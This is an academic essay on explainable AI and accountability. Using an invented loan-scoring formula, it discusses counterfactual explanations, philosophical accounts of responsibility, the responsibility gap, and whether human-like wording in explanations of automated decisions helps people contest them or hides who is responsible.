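# Anthropomorphism and accountability in explainable AI

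## What accountability requires when a decision is automated

A lender that refuses a loan because a computer gave the applicant a low score has automated a decision that a bank clerk used to make. Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI) is the field of research that tries to make such decisions understandable to the people who build the systems and the people the decisions affect. People harmed by a decision usually want to know how it was made and want somebody to answer for it. Explanations are relevant to both, and they often describe the system in human terms, saying that it "considered" a file, "decided" an outcome or had its "reasons". Researchers disagree about whether such wording helps people understand and contest a decision or draws attention away from the organisation that made it.

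### A loan refusal and the ways to explain it

Take a small invented case. A lender scores each applicant with the formula

score = 2 × income in £10,000s − 3 × missed payments + years at current address

and approves anyone who scores 5 or more. One applicant earns £40,000, has missed two payments and has lived at the same address for a year. The score is 8 − 6 + 1 = 3, and the lender refuses.

This formula is an interpretable model, one simple enough for a person to follow how it reaches its output. The applicant could check the refusal with pencil and paper. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and colleagues (2022), in *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms*, call such models transparent, meaning that a person can run the model by hand, explain each part and follow the route to the decision. Their standard example is a linear regression, a weighted sum much like the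 lender's score, provided it isn't needlessly complex.

Many lenders use models far more complex than this formula. A modern machine-learning system may have millions of interconnected variables, and a lender that uses one has to rely on a post-hoc explanation, which is an account of the output produced afterwards by a separate method or by the system itself. The account may be a list of the inputs that mattered most, a simplified version of one decision, or a picture. Any of these can be convincing but wrong. An explanation is faithful if it correctly describes what produced the output. If the lender told our applicant that the postcode was the problem, anyone with the formula could see that the explanation was unfaithful, because the formula does not include the postcode. If the model were opaque, the applicant could not tell from the letter whether the explanation was faithful.

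A counterfactual explanation gives the values that certain variables had and other values that would have changed the decision if everything else had stayed the same. *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) proposed this as a way to explain automated decisions without revealing the system's internal workings. In its example, a lender turns down an applicant with an income of £30,000 but would have accepted them with an income of £45,000. Wachter and colleagues wanted such explanations to help the person concerned understand the decision, give them grounds for contesting it, and show them what to change next time.

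For our applicant, several such statements are true at once.

| What differs | Score | Threshold | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Nothing | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | 5 | Refusal |
| One missed payment instead of two | 8 − 3 + 1 = 6 | 5 | Approval |
| Income of £50,000 | 10 − 6 + 1 = 5 | 5 | Approval |
| Three years at the address | 8 − 6 + 3 = 5 | 5 | Approval |
| A penalty of 2 points per missed payment | 8 − 4 + 1 = 5 | 5 | Approval |
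| A lower threshold | 8 − 6 + 1 = 3 | 3 | Approval |

The usual technical approach is for the lender to put the smallest of these changes in the letter, but comparing pounds, payments and years requires a common scale, and there is no natural one. Barocas, Selbst and Raghavan (2019), in *The Hidden Assumptions Behind Counterfactual Explanations and Principal Reasons*, point out that methods typically take the scale from the spread of the training data. One lender's data might make a year in a job equivalent to £5,000 of income and a competitor's might make it £10,000, so the two could give the same person different advice.

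The advice can also fail when someone follows it. Suppose the lender tells our applicant to earn £10,000 more, and the applicant takes a better job in another town. Income rises to £50,000, years at the address fall to zero, and the score is 10 − 6 + 0 = 4, so the lender refuses again. An applicant who stays put for a year and gets a £5,000 rise scores 9 − 6 + 2 = 5 and passes, with half the increase the lender asked for. Barocas and colleagues make this point with income and length of employment. They worry more broadly about the lender's power over what to disclose. The lender cannot usefully list everything, so it has to choose, and it may choose in its own interests.

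Barocas and colleagues compare counterfactuals with the older "principal reasons" that US credit law obliges lenders to give. One officially suggested way to find these reasons is to compare the applicant with people who only just passed, rather than with the threshold itself, and pick the factors on which the applicant falls furthest below them. Suppose those people average £35,000 in income, one missed payment and one year at their address. Our applicant beats them on income and equals them on address, so the reason for refusal is missed payments. A counterfactual might instead recommend a higher income, even though the applicant already earns more than that average. They read the principal reason as closer to a justification and the counterfactual as closer to practical guidance. I would especially stress their warning that an explanation based on whatever is easiest to change can leave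 people believing they controlled the outcome when it depended on something they could not alter.

The last two rows of the table are as true as the others, yet an ordinary counterfactual explanation would leave them out. Counterfactual explanations, as Wachter and colleagues define them, vary the facts about the applicant and keep the lender's penalty and threshold fixed. But people chose the penalty and threshold too. People decided which records to collect and that income, missed payments and address should count. They set the weights, or chose the data and the goal from which a fitting procedure derived them. They also set the threshold at 5 and decided that a score below it should mean refusal instead of a conversation with a member of staff. Selbst and Barocas (2018) argue in *The Intuitive Appeal of Explainable Machines* that anyone who wants to know why the rules are what they are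 needs an explanation of how people developed the model, as well as an explanation of the model itself.

Different organisations may make these choices. The developer builds the system and is perhaps a software firm that sells credit scores. The deployer, here the lender, uses the system and acts on its outputs. The user is the loan officer who types in the figures, and the affected person is the applicant. They want different things from an explanation. *Explaining Explanations in AI* (2018) contrasts builders, who ask whether a system works as intended, with the people it decides about, who ask whether they are being treated fairly and what they could do differently.

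### Giving an account and facing the consequences

The most widely used definition of accountability in this area comes from Bovens (2007), a scholar of public administration writing about the European Union. *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* defines it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The actor, a person or an organisation, must explain and justify its conduct to the forum, which might be a court, an auditor, a parliament or a professional body. The forum can question the actor and judge the answers, and the actor may face consequences.

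A refusal letter does little to meet this standard. Our lender has partly explained the refusal by telling the applicant about the two missed payments, but it has not justified counting three points against the applicant for each. The applicant can write back, but the lender may be free to ignore the letter, and nobody with any authority has reviewed the decision. Publishing the whole formula would not change that. Bovens holds that transparency falls short of accountability because it need not involve scrutiny by any particular forum. In his view, the possibility of sanctions distinguishes being held to account from merely providing information, even if the forum never imposes them. Bovens prefers the looser word "consequences" because it includes ombudsmen, who in many countries cannot formally punish anyone but are often good at getting redress. An applicant therefore has a forum if they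 can take the refusal to an ombudsman or a court.

The forum also has to decide whom to call. Bovens describes the "problem of many hands", in which policies pass through so many committees and desks that outsiders struggle to work out who contributed what. A forum can address the organisation as a whole, call the person at the top, hold every member liable, or judge each individual by their actual contribution. Bovens finds the individual approach morally the most adequate, but it requires the information that outsiders lack. For the loan, the practical route is to address the lender, which then has to answer for the threshold of 5 regardless of who picked the number, be it a manager, a committee or a consultant.

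Bovens's definition includes both explaining and facing consequences, but one can occur without the other. In *Distinguishing two features of accountability for AI technologies*, Porter, Zimmermann and colleagues (2022) give reasons to keep them separate. More people usually owe an explanation than end up bearing responsibility. An analyst at the lender may have to give evidence in court about the scoring formula, for example, while the employer bears the legal duty and the cost. Machines also lack the capacity to explain. Porter and colleagues treat talk of a system that "explains itself" as shorthand for techniques that let people explain what the system did.

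Their remaining reason concerns what an explanation contains. They distinguish descriptions, causal explanations and normative explanations, using the example of a system that recommends insulin. "The system recommended insulin" is a description, and "the insulin lowered the patient's glucose" is a causal explanation. A normative explanation gives the reasons why insulin was the right treatment, for instance that simpler treatments had failed. In the loan case, "the score was 3" is a description and "with one missed payment it would have been 6" is a causal explanation. A normative explanation would give the reasons why three points per missed payment is a fair penalty. No XAI technique can provide those reasons, so the lender's or developer's staff have to. Porter and colleagues warn that people may be tempted to use the technical data to avoid doing so.

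How much an explanation matters depends on the kind of responsibility at stake. Moral blame depends mainly on the actor's reasons. If engineers fit automatic emergency braking to a car for good reasons and implement it diligently, it would be unfair to blame them for a rare injury. Legal liability often requires much less. Under strict liability, which applies regardless of fault, a court may only have to establish that the defendant stood in the right relation to the harm. So whether a lender owes compensation need not depend on how well anyone has explained its decision.

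### What it means to be responsible

In philosophy, *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability* (Shoemaker, 2011) distinguishes the three conceptions of responsibility in its title. According to Talbert's (2016) review of Shoemaker's later book, *Responsibility from the Margins*, attributability concerns a person's character, answerability the quality of their judgment, and accountability the regard they show for others.

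Suppose the lender's credit manager set the penalty for missed payments without checking whom it would exclude. People might think less of the manager as a person, which is a response to attributability. They might ask why the manager chose three points and not two (with two, our applicant would have passed), which is a reasonable question for someone who is answerable. Or they might resent the manager for disregarding them and demand amends, which treats the manager as accountable. Shoemaker's "accountability" is thus narrower than Bovens's. It concerns anger and sanction when someone flouts the demands of a relationship, whereas Bovens's term covers the whole arrangement of explaining, questioning and judging. Writers on AI often use the word in Bovens's sense.

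Smith's (2012) *Attributability, Answerability, and Accountability*, a reply to Shoemaker's paper of the same main title, argues that answerability is the only kind of moral responsibility, rather than one of three. Shoemaker describes two cases involving a married couple. In one, George keeps giving Martha carnations, her least favourite flowers, on their anniversary, and she is quietly disappointed. In the other, he has affairs and she attacks him with a golf club. Shoemaker thinks the cases involve different kinds of responsibility. For Smith, George is answerable in both, and the affairs are just a worse failure. If Martha lost her temper about the carnations, nothing about George would have changed, so it would be odd if he had acquired a new kind of responsibility.

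For automated decisions, the more useful part of Smith's argument is the distinction between two kinds of "why" question. Someone who asks "Why are you so short?" can at most be asking for an explanatory reason, because nobody can justify their height. Someone who asks about a person's conduct or attitudes can be asking for a justifying reason, one that the person took to count in favour of what they did. The arithmetic is a complete explanatory answer to "Why did I score 3?", but someone who asks "Why does a missed payment lower the score by three points?" is asking for a justification, and that question makes sense only when put to whoever set or accepted the penalty.

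A system that produces fluent reasons can look answerable without being answerable. Lima and colleagues observe that Shoemaker ties answerability to the ability to cite the reasons for one's actions, and suggest that a system with post-hoc explanations may therefore look like a fitting target of blame. Experiments have found that people blame automated systems with or without explanations. On Smith's account, answerability requires reasons that reflect the agent's own evaluative judgments, and a sentence generated to accompany an output does not establish that the system made any such judgments.

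### The responsibility gap

So far there has always been a person or a firm to answer for a decision. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argues that with learning machines there may be no one. The paper holds that people can be responsible for an action only if they know the particular facts surrounding it and have control, meaning they can decide freely among suitable alternatives. With ordinary machines, we can use these conditions to identify who is responsible. The manufacturer specifies how the device behaves and, through the operating manual, passes control to the operator. Someone who burns the house down while using a candle normally is therefore responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

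Hand-written software fits this pattern. The programmer writes every statement, can inspect the program at any time, and is to blame for its errors. Our loan formula also fits, and it leaves no gap because the lender knows each weight and can change any of them immediately.

If the lender replaces the formula with a neural network that keeps adjusting itself as repayments come in, what the system has learned is spread across a large matrix of weights. Matthias holds that people can only infer it indirectly, by testing. If the system also learns by trial and error while in use, mistakes become part of how it works. Matthias imagines an adaptive lift that leaves an executive waiting for half an hour on the 34th floor, causing a large financial loss. The manufacturer could not have predicted that failure, because the lift had changed its own settings to suit the traffic in the building. It would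 be unjust to blame the manufacturer, and there is nobody else to blame. A responsibility gap is a case like this, in which a system causes harm and no person seems to have had the control or knowledge needed to be responsible.

The argument is strongest for single outputs. The lender may well have been unable to foresee that the network would refuse this applicant on this day. But it knew that it was installing a system whose individual decisions it could not foresee, and it chose the data, the threshold and the consequences of a low score. Matthias partly concedes this in a footnote, accepting that the lift's maker might be responsible for selling such lifts without proper warning of the dangers. Matthias calls that "a different point", however, and adds that there may have been no safer system to sell. For a lender, which could go back to a three-term formula, responsibility for choosing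 the system looks like the main point. Matthias would reply that some tasks are too complex for simple, checkable programs and that society will not give up those tasks. That is more persuasive for planetary exploration than for a loan of this kind.

### Human terms in the observer, the product and the wording

The lender could write to the applicant, "We refused your application because it scored 3 and we require 5." It could instead write, "The system considered your missed payments and decided to refuse your application." Or it could have an assistant named Clara say in a warm voice, "I've looked carefully at your file, and I'm sorry."

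"Considered" and "decided" are mental-state language, meaning words for thinking or knowing applied to a system. Clara's name, voice and first-person speech are features of the product. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (Freire, Nahon and colleagues, 2026) calls the deliberate use of such cues anthropomorphic design. Mental-state language and anthropomorphic design can both be called human-like framing, since each presents the system as if it were a person. Anthropomorphism is an observer's attribution of human qualities, such as beliefs, intentions or feelings, to something that is not human. The same script may convince one applicant that Clara felt sorry and leave another unconvinced, and only the first has anthropomorphised the system.

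Framing and attribution do not always go together. Freire and colleagues recall a classic experiment in which people watched an animation of moving triangles and circles and saw pursuit, conflict and fear, although the shapes had no faces or voices. They also cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett's point that it is often easiest to predict a chess program's next move by saying that it "wants" to protect its queen. Someone can say this without believing that the program wants anything, and a loan officer who remarks that the computer "didn't like" an application may be talking in the same way. An experiment that swaps one verb for another therefore tests something different from one that adds a face, and neither shows what people believe about the system unless the researchers ask.

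When researchers do ask, they usually measure mind perception, which is how far an observer believes that a thing can plan and act (agency) or feel (experience). People can attribute one without the other. The applicant might believe that the scoring system weighs evidence competently and still find it absurd that it could feel pity.

Mental-state language also affects who appears in the sentence. "We refused your application" has the lender as its subject, while "the system decided to refuse your application" leaves out both the lender and the people who chose the weights. Lima and colleagues worry that post-hoc explanations encourage people to put the system in the lender's place, because a system that seems to give reasons can also seem to be the party that owes them. Defenders of human terms reply that people already understand decisions through reasons and intentions, and that an applicant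 who cannot follow an explanation cannot contest it either. Others would assign some of the responsibility to the system itself. The three positions disagree about whether reading that the system considered two missed payments and decided to refuse makes an applicant more or less able to identify the people who set the penalty at three points and the threshold at five, and to hold them accountable for the decision.

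## The case for explaining machine decisions in human terms

If people already understand decisions through reasons and intentions, explaining a scoring system's decisions in those terms should help more of them to predict the system, argue with its output and take responsibility for acting on it. This argument does not require the system to have a mind. Its philosophical basis goes back more than fifty years, to a discussion of computer chess.

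### Three ways to predict a machine

In *Intentional Systems*, Dennett (1971) describes three strategies, or "stances", that a human player might use to predict a chess-playing computer's next move. A player who takes the physical stance works out the move from the machine's physical state and the laws of nature. This is possible in principle, but there are far too many variables, and people normally keep the physical stance for breakdowns, as when they predict that nothing will happen because the machine isn't plugged in. A player who takes the design stance must know the program and follows its instructions, assuming that every part works as designed. A player who takes the intentional stance ignores the program and predicts the move that would be most rational given the computer's goals and its information about the board.

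Even in 1971 the best chess programs were too complex for their own designers to predict by following the code. People could still predict a program's moves, though not perfectly, by treating the computer as an opponent that wanted to win. According to Dennett, this intentional stance is useful when there is reason to think a system is well designed for its goals and when predicting it from its design or its physics is impractical. The choice of stance is practical, so the same person can play against the machine from the intentional stance, reprogram it from the design stance and repair it from the physical stance.

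Dennett thinks we shouldn't worry about whether a chess-playing computer really has beliefs, since a player who prefers to talk about its "information-store" will make the same predictions. He also imagines attributing beliefs to creatures on a distant planet, and calls this "conceptually innocent anthropomorphizing" because it carries over only rationality, perception and action, and no human feelings or tastes. Datteri (2025), in *Folk Ontological Stances Towards Robots*, applies the point to robots and adds that few researchers have set out to study whether people believe robots really have minds.

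Our lender's three-term formula fails Dennett's test for the intentional stance. Anyone can work out the score of 3, so attributing beliefs to the formula adds nothing. A neural network with hundreds of inputs is a better candidate. A loan officer who can't trace its arithmetic might still reason that its goal is to identify people who will repay and that it has a record of the applicant's two missed payments, so it will probably recommend refusal.

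That reasoning will often be right, but it assumes that the network behaves like a well-designed system. Dennett admits that such predictions fail when the design has a weakness. Suppose the network has learned from old data to penalise applicants who live in a certain postcode. An officer who reasons from the network's goals won't expect this, and an applicant harmed by it has an unusually good reason to complain. The intentional stance is therefore better for anticipating ordinary decisions than for finding faulty ones.

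In *Explaining Machine Learning Decisions*, Zerilli (2022) counts the generalisations a network has acquired in training, including the bad ones, among its "beliefs". The best-known example is an image classifier that told wolves from huskies by whether there was snow in the picture, because the wolves in its training photographs generally stood in snow. In Zerilli's terms, the system "believes" that snow indicates a wolf. Anyone who knows what a wolf is can see that this is a poor reason without knowing the network's weights. Zerilli makes the same point about a tool that scores prisoners for parole. If someone could show that the tool treated Hispanic heritage as a sign of criminality, the prisoner could challenge the score in court without any account of the underlying calculation.

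Researchers discovered the reliance on snow by testing the model rather than by thinking about its goals, and only then could anyone express it as a belief. Zerilli also accepts that some cases need a deeper explanation. A medical system might associate asthma with recovery from pneumonia, and a doctor told only that the system "believes" this would not know how to interpret it. The association probably exists because hospitals treat asthmatic patients more aggressively.

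### How people explain things to one another

Dennett's argument is about prediction. The case for using human terms in explanations also draws on psychology, largely through Miller's *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (2018). Miller complains that most researchers in explainable AI rely on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. The paper surveys more than 250 social science publications, from which Miller draws four main findings.

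People ask contrastive questions. Our applicant wants to know why the lender refused instead of approving, or perhaps why it refused them and approved a colleague on the same salary. People also expect a selection of causes rather than a complete list, which may be endless. Explainers pick one or two, with some bias in how they pick. Causes satisfy people more than probabilities do, so a letter that quotes the default rate among people with two missed payments will disappoint unless it also explains why missed payments are linked to default. Finally, explanation is part of a conversation, and a good explainer adjusts it to what they think the other person already believes.

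A lender could meet all four of these requirements without using any mental verbs. "We refused you, and would have approved you with one missed payment instead of two" is contrastive and selective, cites a cause and addresses the applicant. To get from Miller's findings to human terms, defenders rely on an argument by Maartje de Graaf and Bertram Malle, which Miller reports. De Graaf and Malle infer that because people assign human-like traits to artificial agents, they will expect explanations in the framework they use for human behaviour. In that framework, people explain a deliberate act by the agent's reasons, meaning what the agent believed and wanted, and a stumble or a sneeze only by its cause. On this view, a passenger whose self-driving car brakes suddenly will want to hear that it was making way for a cyclist, and will not be satisfied with a description of the braking circuit.

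The claim that people expect explanations in human terms gives designers a good reason not to hand the public a table of model weights. But people's expectations can be wrong. If applicants wrongly assume that a credit score rests on something like a clerk's judgment, a letter written as though it did will meet their expectations without correcting their mistake.

### What explanations leave people to guess

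Even when designers avoid mental-state language, people may still attribute mental states to the system. Jacovi, Bastings and colleagues (2022) build on this possibility in *Diagnosing AI Explanation Methods with Folk Concepts of Behavior*. They check which "folk concepts" each explanation method covers. These concepts, taken from psychology, are the categories ordinary people use to understand behaviour.

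The running example is a self-driving car that crashes into a wall. The speed limit was 20 km/h, but debris on the camera led the software to misread the sign as 50. The car drove at 50, hit a bump that its sensors had not detected, left the road and crashed. The misreading is an internal representation, meaning how the system represents the world. The sign and the debris are representation causes, because changing either would have changed that representation. The bump is an external cause, because it contributed to the crash but did not affect how the software read the sign. A contrast case is an alternative in which one of these differs, such as the same drive with a clean camera.

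Jacovi and colleagues find that every method they examine leaves out at least one of these parts, and they expect that readers will guess at what is missing.

| Method | What it supplies | What the reader has to guess |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that mattered | A cause of the representation | How the system represents that part and, for text, which change would have mattered |
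| Influence functions, which find training examples that affected the output | A cause and a contrast case | What the system represents as common to the two examples |
| Concept attribution by methods such as TCAV, which look for a human concept in the system's internal state | A representation | What in the input caused it, and the contrast case |
| Explanations that a model generates in ordinary language | A representation | What in the input caused it, and the contrast case |

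Suppose a classifier labels an animal in a photograph a carnivore, and concept attribution shows that the concept "whiskers" played a part. A reader will assume that the whiskers in the picture were responsible. If the model actually mistook blades of grass for whiskers, the reader will be surprised when it calls a rabbit in a meadow a carnivore. A loan officer can make a similar mistake. If a report highlights "missed payments: 2", the officer may assume that the network treats missed payments as a sign of low funds, and so expect it to approve a wealthy applicant with the same record, but the network may still reject that applicant.

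As a remedy, Jacovi and colleagues propose stating the whole story, including the representation, and letting people question the system until it no longer surprises them. They call anthropomorphism potentially damaging, note that explanations in natural language may strengthen it, and mention removing it altogether as one possible response. They argue that an explanation has to deal with it in some way.

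They count an explanation as successful if it gives the reader a coherent picture of the system, meaning one that further observations of its behaviour don't contradict. Faithfulness helps but isn't strictly necessary. This standard suits a loan officer, who sees hundreds of decisions and will eventually notice that wealthy applicants with missed payments are refused too. But an applicant sees only their own refusal, so a false explanation of it can stay coherent indefinitely.

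### An experiment with self-driving cars

*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) reports the best direct test of whether people like purpose-based explanations of machines. The researchers made short animated videos of 14 traffic situations, seen from above, with one car in blue. In the first of two studies, 54 people in the United States each watched seven videos and wrote about the blue car in response to four prompts. One prompt asked for a description. The other three invited different kinds of explanation: purpose-based (why the car took these actions over others to reach its goal), mechanistic (how the situation had influenced the car) and counterfactual (what changes to the scene would have made it act differently). Half the participants read that the car was self-driving, and the other half read only that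 it was a car.

In the second study, 382 new participants rated these texts, except for the plain descriptions. Each participant watched one video and read 13 explanations of it. They rated how much each explanation concerned the car's goals, desires or intentions, and how satisfying, complete and detailed it was. Gyevnar and colleagues averaged the last three ratings to measure quality.

Purpose and mechanistic explanations both did slightly better than counterfactual ones, with regression coefficients of 0.09 for the purpose prompt and 0.10 for the mechanistic prompt. The evidence for a preference for purpose over mechanism comes from the raters' own judgments. The more they thought an explanation concerned the car's goals, the higher they rated its quality, and this predicted quality better than whether the explanation mentioned other road users or the road layout. However, the same people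 gave both ratings, so some may have judged an explanation to be more about the car's goals because they already liked it.

People also mentioned purposes without being asked. Of 361 texts that were supposed only to describe what the car did, 138 (38%) contained phrases such as "to let" or "in order to".

Believing that a computer rather than a person was driving made no detectable difference to the quality of the writers' explanations or to how much these seemed to concern goals. Gyevnar and colleagues conclude that people have no qualms about ascribing beliefs and desires to autonomous vehicles. This holds for the writers, but the experiment did not test whether readers accept explanations that refer to purposes as readily for a machine as for a human driver, because all the raters answered questions about a "self-driving car".

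This study gives defenders of human terms only limited support, for two reasons. Gyevnar and colleagues measured how good an explanation seemed, which leaves open whether explanations by purpose help people predict what the car will do. They also define such explanations broadly enough to include ones that mention no mental states. One of the highest-rated explanations was that the car acted to obey traffic laws and keep pedestrians safe, which gives its behaviour a purpose without necessarily attributing thoughts to the car.

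Credit scoring may differ from driving. Gyevnar and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which people found counterfactual explanations more satisfying than mechanistic ones for an algorithm that judged whether someone was over the legal alcohol limit for driving. They suspect that counterfactuals do well when the system applies a simple rule, and our lender's formula is a simple rule. For a refused credit application, they suggest that people might reasonably expect an explanation in terms of the bank's monetary goals, which are not goals of the model itself.

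They also warn that after an accident, a company might describe the car's actions as if a person had taken them, to draw attention away from the car's designers. Designers might do the same unintentionally, since a sentence such as "The car wanted to avoid the pedestrian" is likely to encourage anthropomorphism, with effects that are hard to foresee. Experiments have since tested whether such wording affects blame.

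### Why the person who decides needs reasons

The argument so far has been about understanding. In *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence*, Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) argue that holding somebody responsible also requires reasons. They imagine Herbert, a human resources manager whose company uses a hiring system, and April, an applicant whom the system ranks low because she is a Black woman.

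Baum and colleagues start from the claim that somebody ought to be morally responsible for what happened to April. People who risk blame have a motive to be careful, and April, unlike the victim of a natural disaster, should be able to demand an apology from someone. The obvious candidates are the people who built or bought the system, but the problem of many hands applies to them, as does Matthias's problem of outputs that nobody could have foreseen. They may even have done nothing wrong, if theirs is the least biased system that anyone could have built. Baum and colleagues conclude that many decisions need a human in the loop, who receives the system's output as a recommendation and then decides.

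Putting Herbert in the loop isn't enough, because responsibility has an epistemic condition. People are directly responsible for an action only if they are in a position to know what they are doing, under the description that matters. Someone who flips a light switch and, through an unforeseeable fault, electrocutes a neighbour is directly responsible for turning on the light but not for the electrocution. If Herbert follows an accredited system that he has no reason to suspect, he knows that he is rejecting April but can't know that he is discriminating against her. If an explanation showed him that the ranking depended heavily on her university, hobbies and postcode, he might notice that the university was a historically Black one and start to ask questions.

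Baum and colleagues then consider what happens when Herbert and the system disagree. Herbert has put April in his top three applicants, for good but not conclusive reasons, and the system leaves her out. The system may be biased, or it may have detected that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs. Without an explanation Herbert can't tell which, so his choice would be arbitrary either way. He could go by past performance, but it is often hard to establish how good his or the system's past choices were. An unexplained recommendation is therefore pointless when it matches the choice Herbert would have made anyway, and when it doesn't match, it deprives him of the knowledge that would make him responsible for the decision.

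To settle the disagreement, Herbert needs to know which considerations the system relied on, whether each counted for or against April, and how heavily. He can then see whether the dispute is about a fact, such as how much experience she has, or about how much weight that fact deserves. A counterfactual is less useful. Suppose he learns that the system would have recommended April if her mother had not bribed Yale to admit her. The bribe might count against April directly, or it might only cancel the credit she would otherwise get for a Yale degree. Herbert might accept only one of these reasons, and the counterfactual does not show which one the system used.

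The argument is weakest where it sets aside the builders and buyers. Our lender has to answer for its penalty and threshold whether or not the loan officer understood the score. Baum and colleagues do accept that companies can bear indirect responsibility alongside the human in the loop, and that the law may hold them liable on other grounds. They would also tolerate full automation where stakes are very low or there is no time for a handover. Their argument works better as a limit on what an employer may ask of its staff. A lender that gives its officers only a score and tells them to use their judgment can't fairly blame them when the score turns out to be biased.

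### One standard for people and machines

Critics often object that explaining a machine's decision with a short list of reasons leaves out nearly everything that happens inside a complex model. Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) reply in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making* that much human decision-making is opaque too. They suspect that people hold machines to an unrealistically high standard because they overestimate how much they could learn about a human decision. Young (2022), writing for the British Psychological Society, reports that Andrea Bonezzi and colleagues similarly blame the double standard on people's mistaken belief that they understand how others decide.

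Zerilli's later paper uses the comparison to defend explanations in terms of beliefs and desires. When a council bans tall buildings, it gives the two or three considerations that mattered to most of its members. It might say that it wants to protect local parks and believes the ban is necessary to do so, and nobody asks for scans of the councillors' brains. Zerilli argues that if this kind of explanation is good enough from people who decide about others' rights, it should be good enough from machines in the same position, unless there is a particular reason to ask for more.

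Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, breaks the 2018 argument into two premises before opposing it. The first is that opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers, and the second is that, if they are, it is a mistake to want them to be more transparent. Günther and Kasirzadeh, in *Algorithmic and human decision making*, also reject a single standard and specify two kinds of situation in which algorithms should meet a higher standard than humans.

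Even if people understand their own decisions poorly, a lender's scoring model should probably meet a higher standard than a clerk. An applicant refused by a clerk can question the clerk or the clerk's manager and hold them to the answer. A clerk's prejudices also affect only the files that clerk handles, whereas a penalty in a scoring model affects every applicant. Still, the comparison with people answers the objection that incomplete explanations are worthless, because that objection would also rule out nearly every explanation people give. A separate and more serious problem is that the stated reasons may not be the ones that produced the output.

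### Whose reasons the loan letter should give

None of these writers needs the system to have reasons in the way that a person does. Baum and colleagues count a piece of information as one of the system's reasons if it plays the right part in determining the output, whether or not the system is aware of it. Zerilli treats a model's beliefs as things that play the role beliefs play when we interpret a person, but concedes that an explanation without such terms would work equally well if it were as brief and as useful for predicting the system. The human who relies on the output, such as Herbert or the loan officer, does need reasons in the full sense, because that person has to accept or reject each consideration and then answer for the choice.

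This makes it possible to separate the content of a reason from the mental verb that often comes with it. The lender could send our applicant any of these letters:

> Your score was 3. We require 5.

> The system was encouraged by your income but worried by your two missed payments. It decided that lending to you was too risky.

> We add points for income and time at an address, and subtract points for missed payments. You gained 8 points for income and 1 for your year at your address, and lost 6 for two missed payments. Your total is 3, and we lend at 5 or above.

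A letter saying that the system was worried about an applicant's two missed payments is more useful to the applicant than a bare score. The applicant learns which facts counted, whether each counted for or against them, and which outweighed the others. They can then dispute a fact, for example if the bank recorded one of the missed payments by mistake, or the weight given to it, for example if they missed both payments while in hospital.

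The letter leaves out the figures, so the applicant can't work out that correcting one missed payment would be enough to get the loan approved. "Worried" and "risky" don't correspond to anything in the formula, which only adds and subtracts. They also suggest that the system looked at the applicant's circumstances and that news of the hospital stay might reassure it. The formula has no term for hospital stays, so only a member of staff could take the stay into account, and the letter doesn't mention any staff.

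The letter that begins "We count" keeps what the applicant gained and restores the figures. It explains the decision in terms of the lender's reasons. It still doesn't justify taking off three points for each missed payment, but the applicant can see that the lender is the one to ask.

That letter would be much harder to write if the lender used a neural network, which may not deduct a fixed number of points for a missed payment. Baum and colleagues suggest building a simpler model that behaves like the original for similar cases and taking the reasons from it, so "You lost 6 points" would be an estimate. The more complex the system, the more the lender has to rely on such loose summaries, and the harder they are for applicants to check.

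## The case that human-like explanations conceal human responsibility

Critics of human-like explanations think they draw attention away from the people responsible for a decision, and that some organisations benefit from this. This concern is older than modern machine learning. For example, a letter saying that the system was worried about two missed payments tells an applicant something about the decision, but someone who takes the wording literally may complain about the system and never ask who set the penalty for missed payments.

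### The computer as scapegoat

In 1996 Helen Nissenbaum warned that people were ceasing to answer for harm once computers had a part in it. She and her co-authors restate the argument for machine learning in *Accountability in an Algorithmic Society* (Cooper, Laufer and colleagues, 2022). It starts from the philosopher Joel Feinberg's view that people are to blame for a harm if they caused it by acting faultily. Accountable people step forward and answer for such harms. Nissenbaum described four barriers to this. One is the problem of many hands, which Bovens also describes. The others are that developers treat bugs as a natural hazard, software firms own their products but disclaim liability in the licence terms, and people blame the computer.

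Nissenbaum thought people blame computers because computers have taken over work that used to belong to someone in a position of responsibility. People would blame a clerk who wrongly refused a loan, so they blame the program that now does the clerk's job. Having found one explanation for the error, they look no further, and "the further role and responsibility of human agents tend to be underestimated". Nissenbaum compared this to blaming the bullet for a shooting, when the bullet played a causal part but didn't intend anything.

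The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computing and Moral Responsibility* lists other reasons why people are tempted to blame a computer. It is often the immediate cause of the harm, while its programmers are far away. People readily attribute intentions to it, especially if its interface imitates a person. They also expect too much of it and feel let down when it fails. Anyone who blames the computer and assumes that only one party can be responsible will stop investigating.

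Nissenbaum cited *It's the Computer's Fault* (Friedman and Millett, 1995), an early study of how people talk about computer errors. It was based on 90-minute interviews with 29 male computer science students about two errors. In one, a computer gave a cancer patient too much radiation, and in the other, a system that rated job seekers rejected a qualified worker. Of the students, 79% thought computers could make decisions and 45% thought computers could have intentions. About 21% consistently blamed the computer for the error. It made no significant difference whether the computer ran unattended, had a junior operator or worked under a senior professional.

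I don't think these results support the scapegoat argument as well as the headline figure suggests. When students blamed the computer, 96% of their justifications referred to its part in the chain of events, whereas 80% of their justifications for blaming people referred to a failure to meet some reasonable standard, such as negligence. "Blaming" the computer may therefore have meant little more than that it caused the harm. Most students who thought computers could decide things didn't blame them, and all of those students added that computers decide differently from humans. The scapegoat argument also depends on students who blamed the computer blaming people less, and the published results don't show whether they did. The sample was 29 computing students, whose reactions may be a poor guide to a loan applicant's.

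Cooper and colleagues think the problem has grown since then, because developers and commentators now describe systems as intelligent, which implies that the systems act on their own. They also object to the phrase "accountable algorithms", which is popular among people who want more accountability. They think it places the obligation on the technology instead of on its developers, owners and operators.

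### Anthropomorphism as exaggeration and as fallacy

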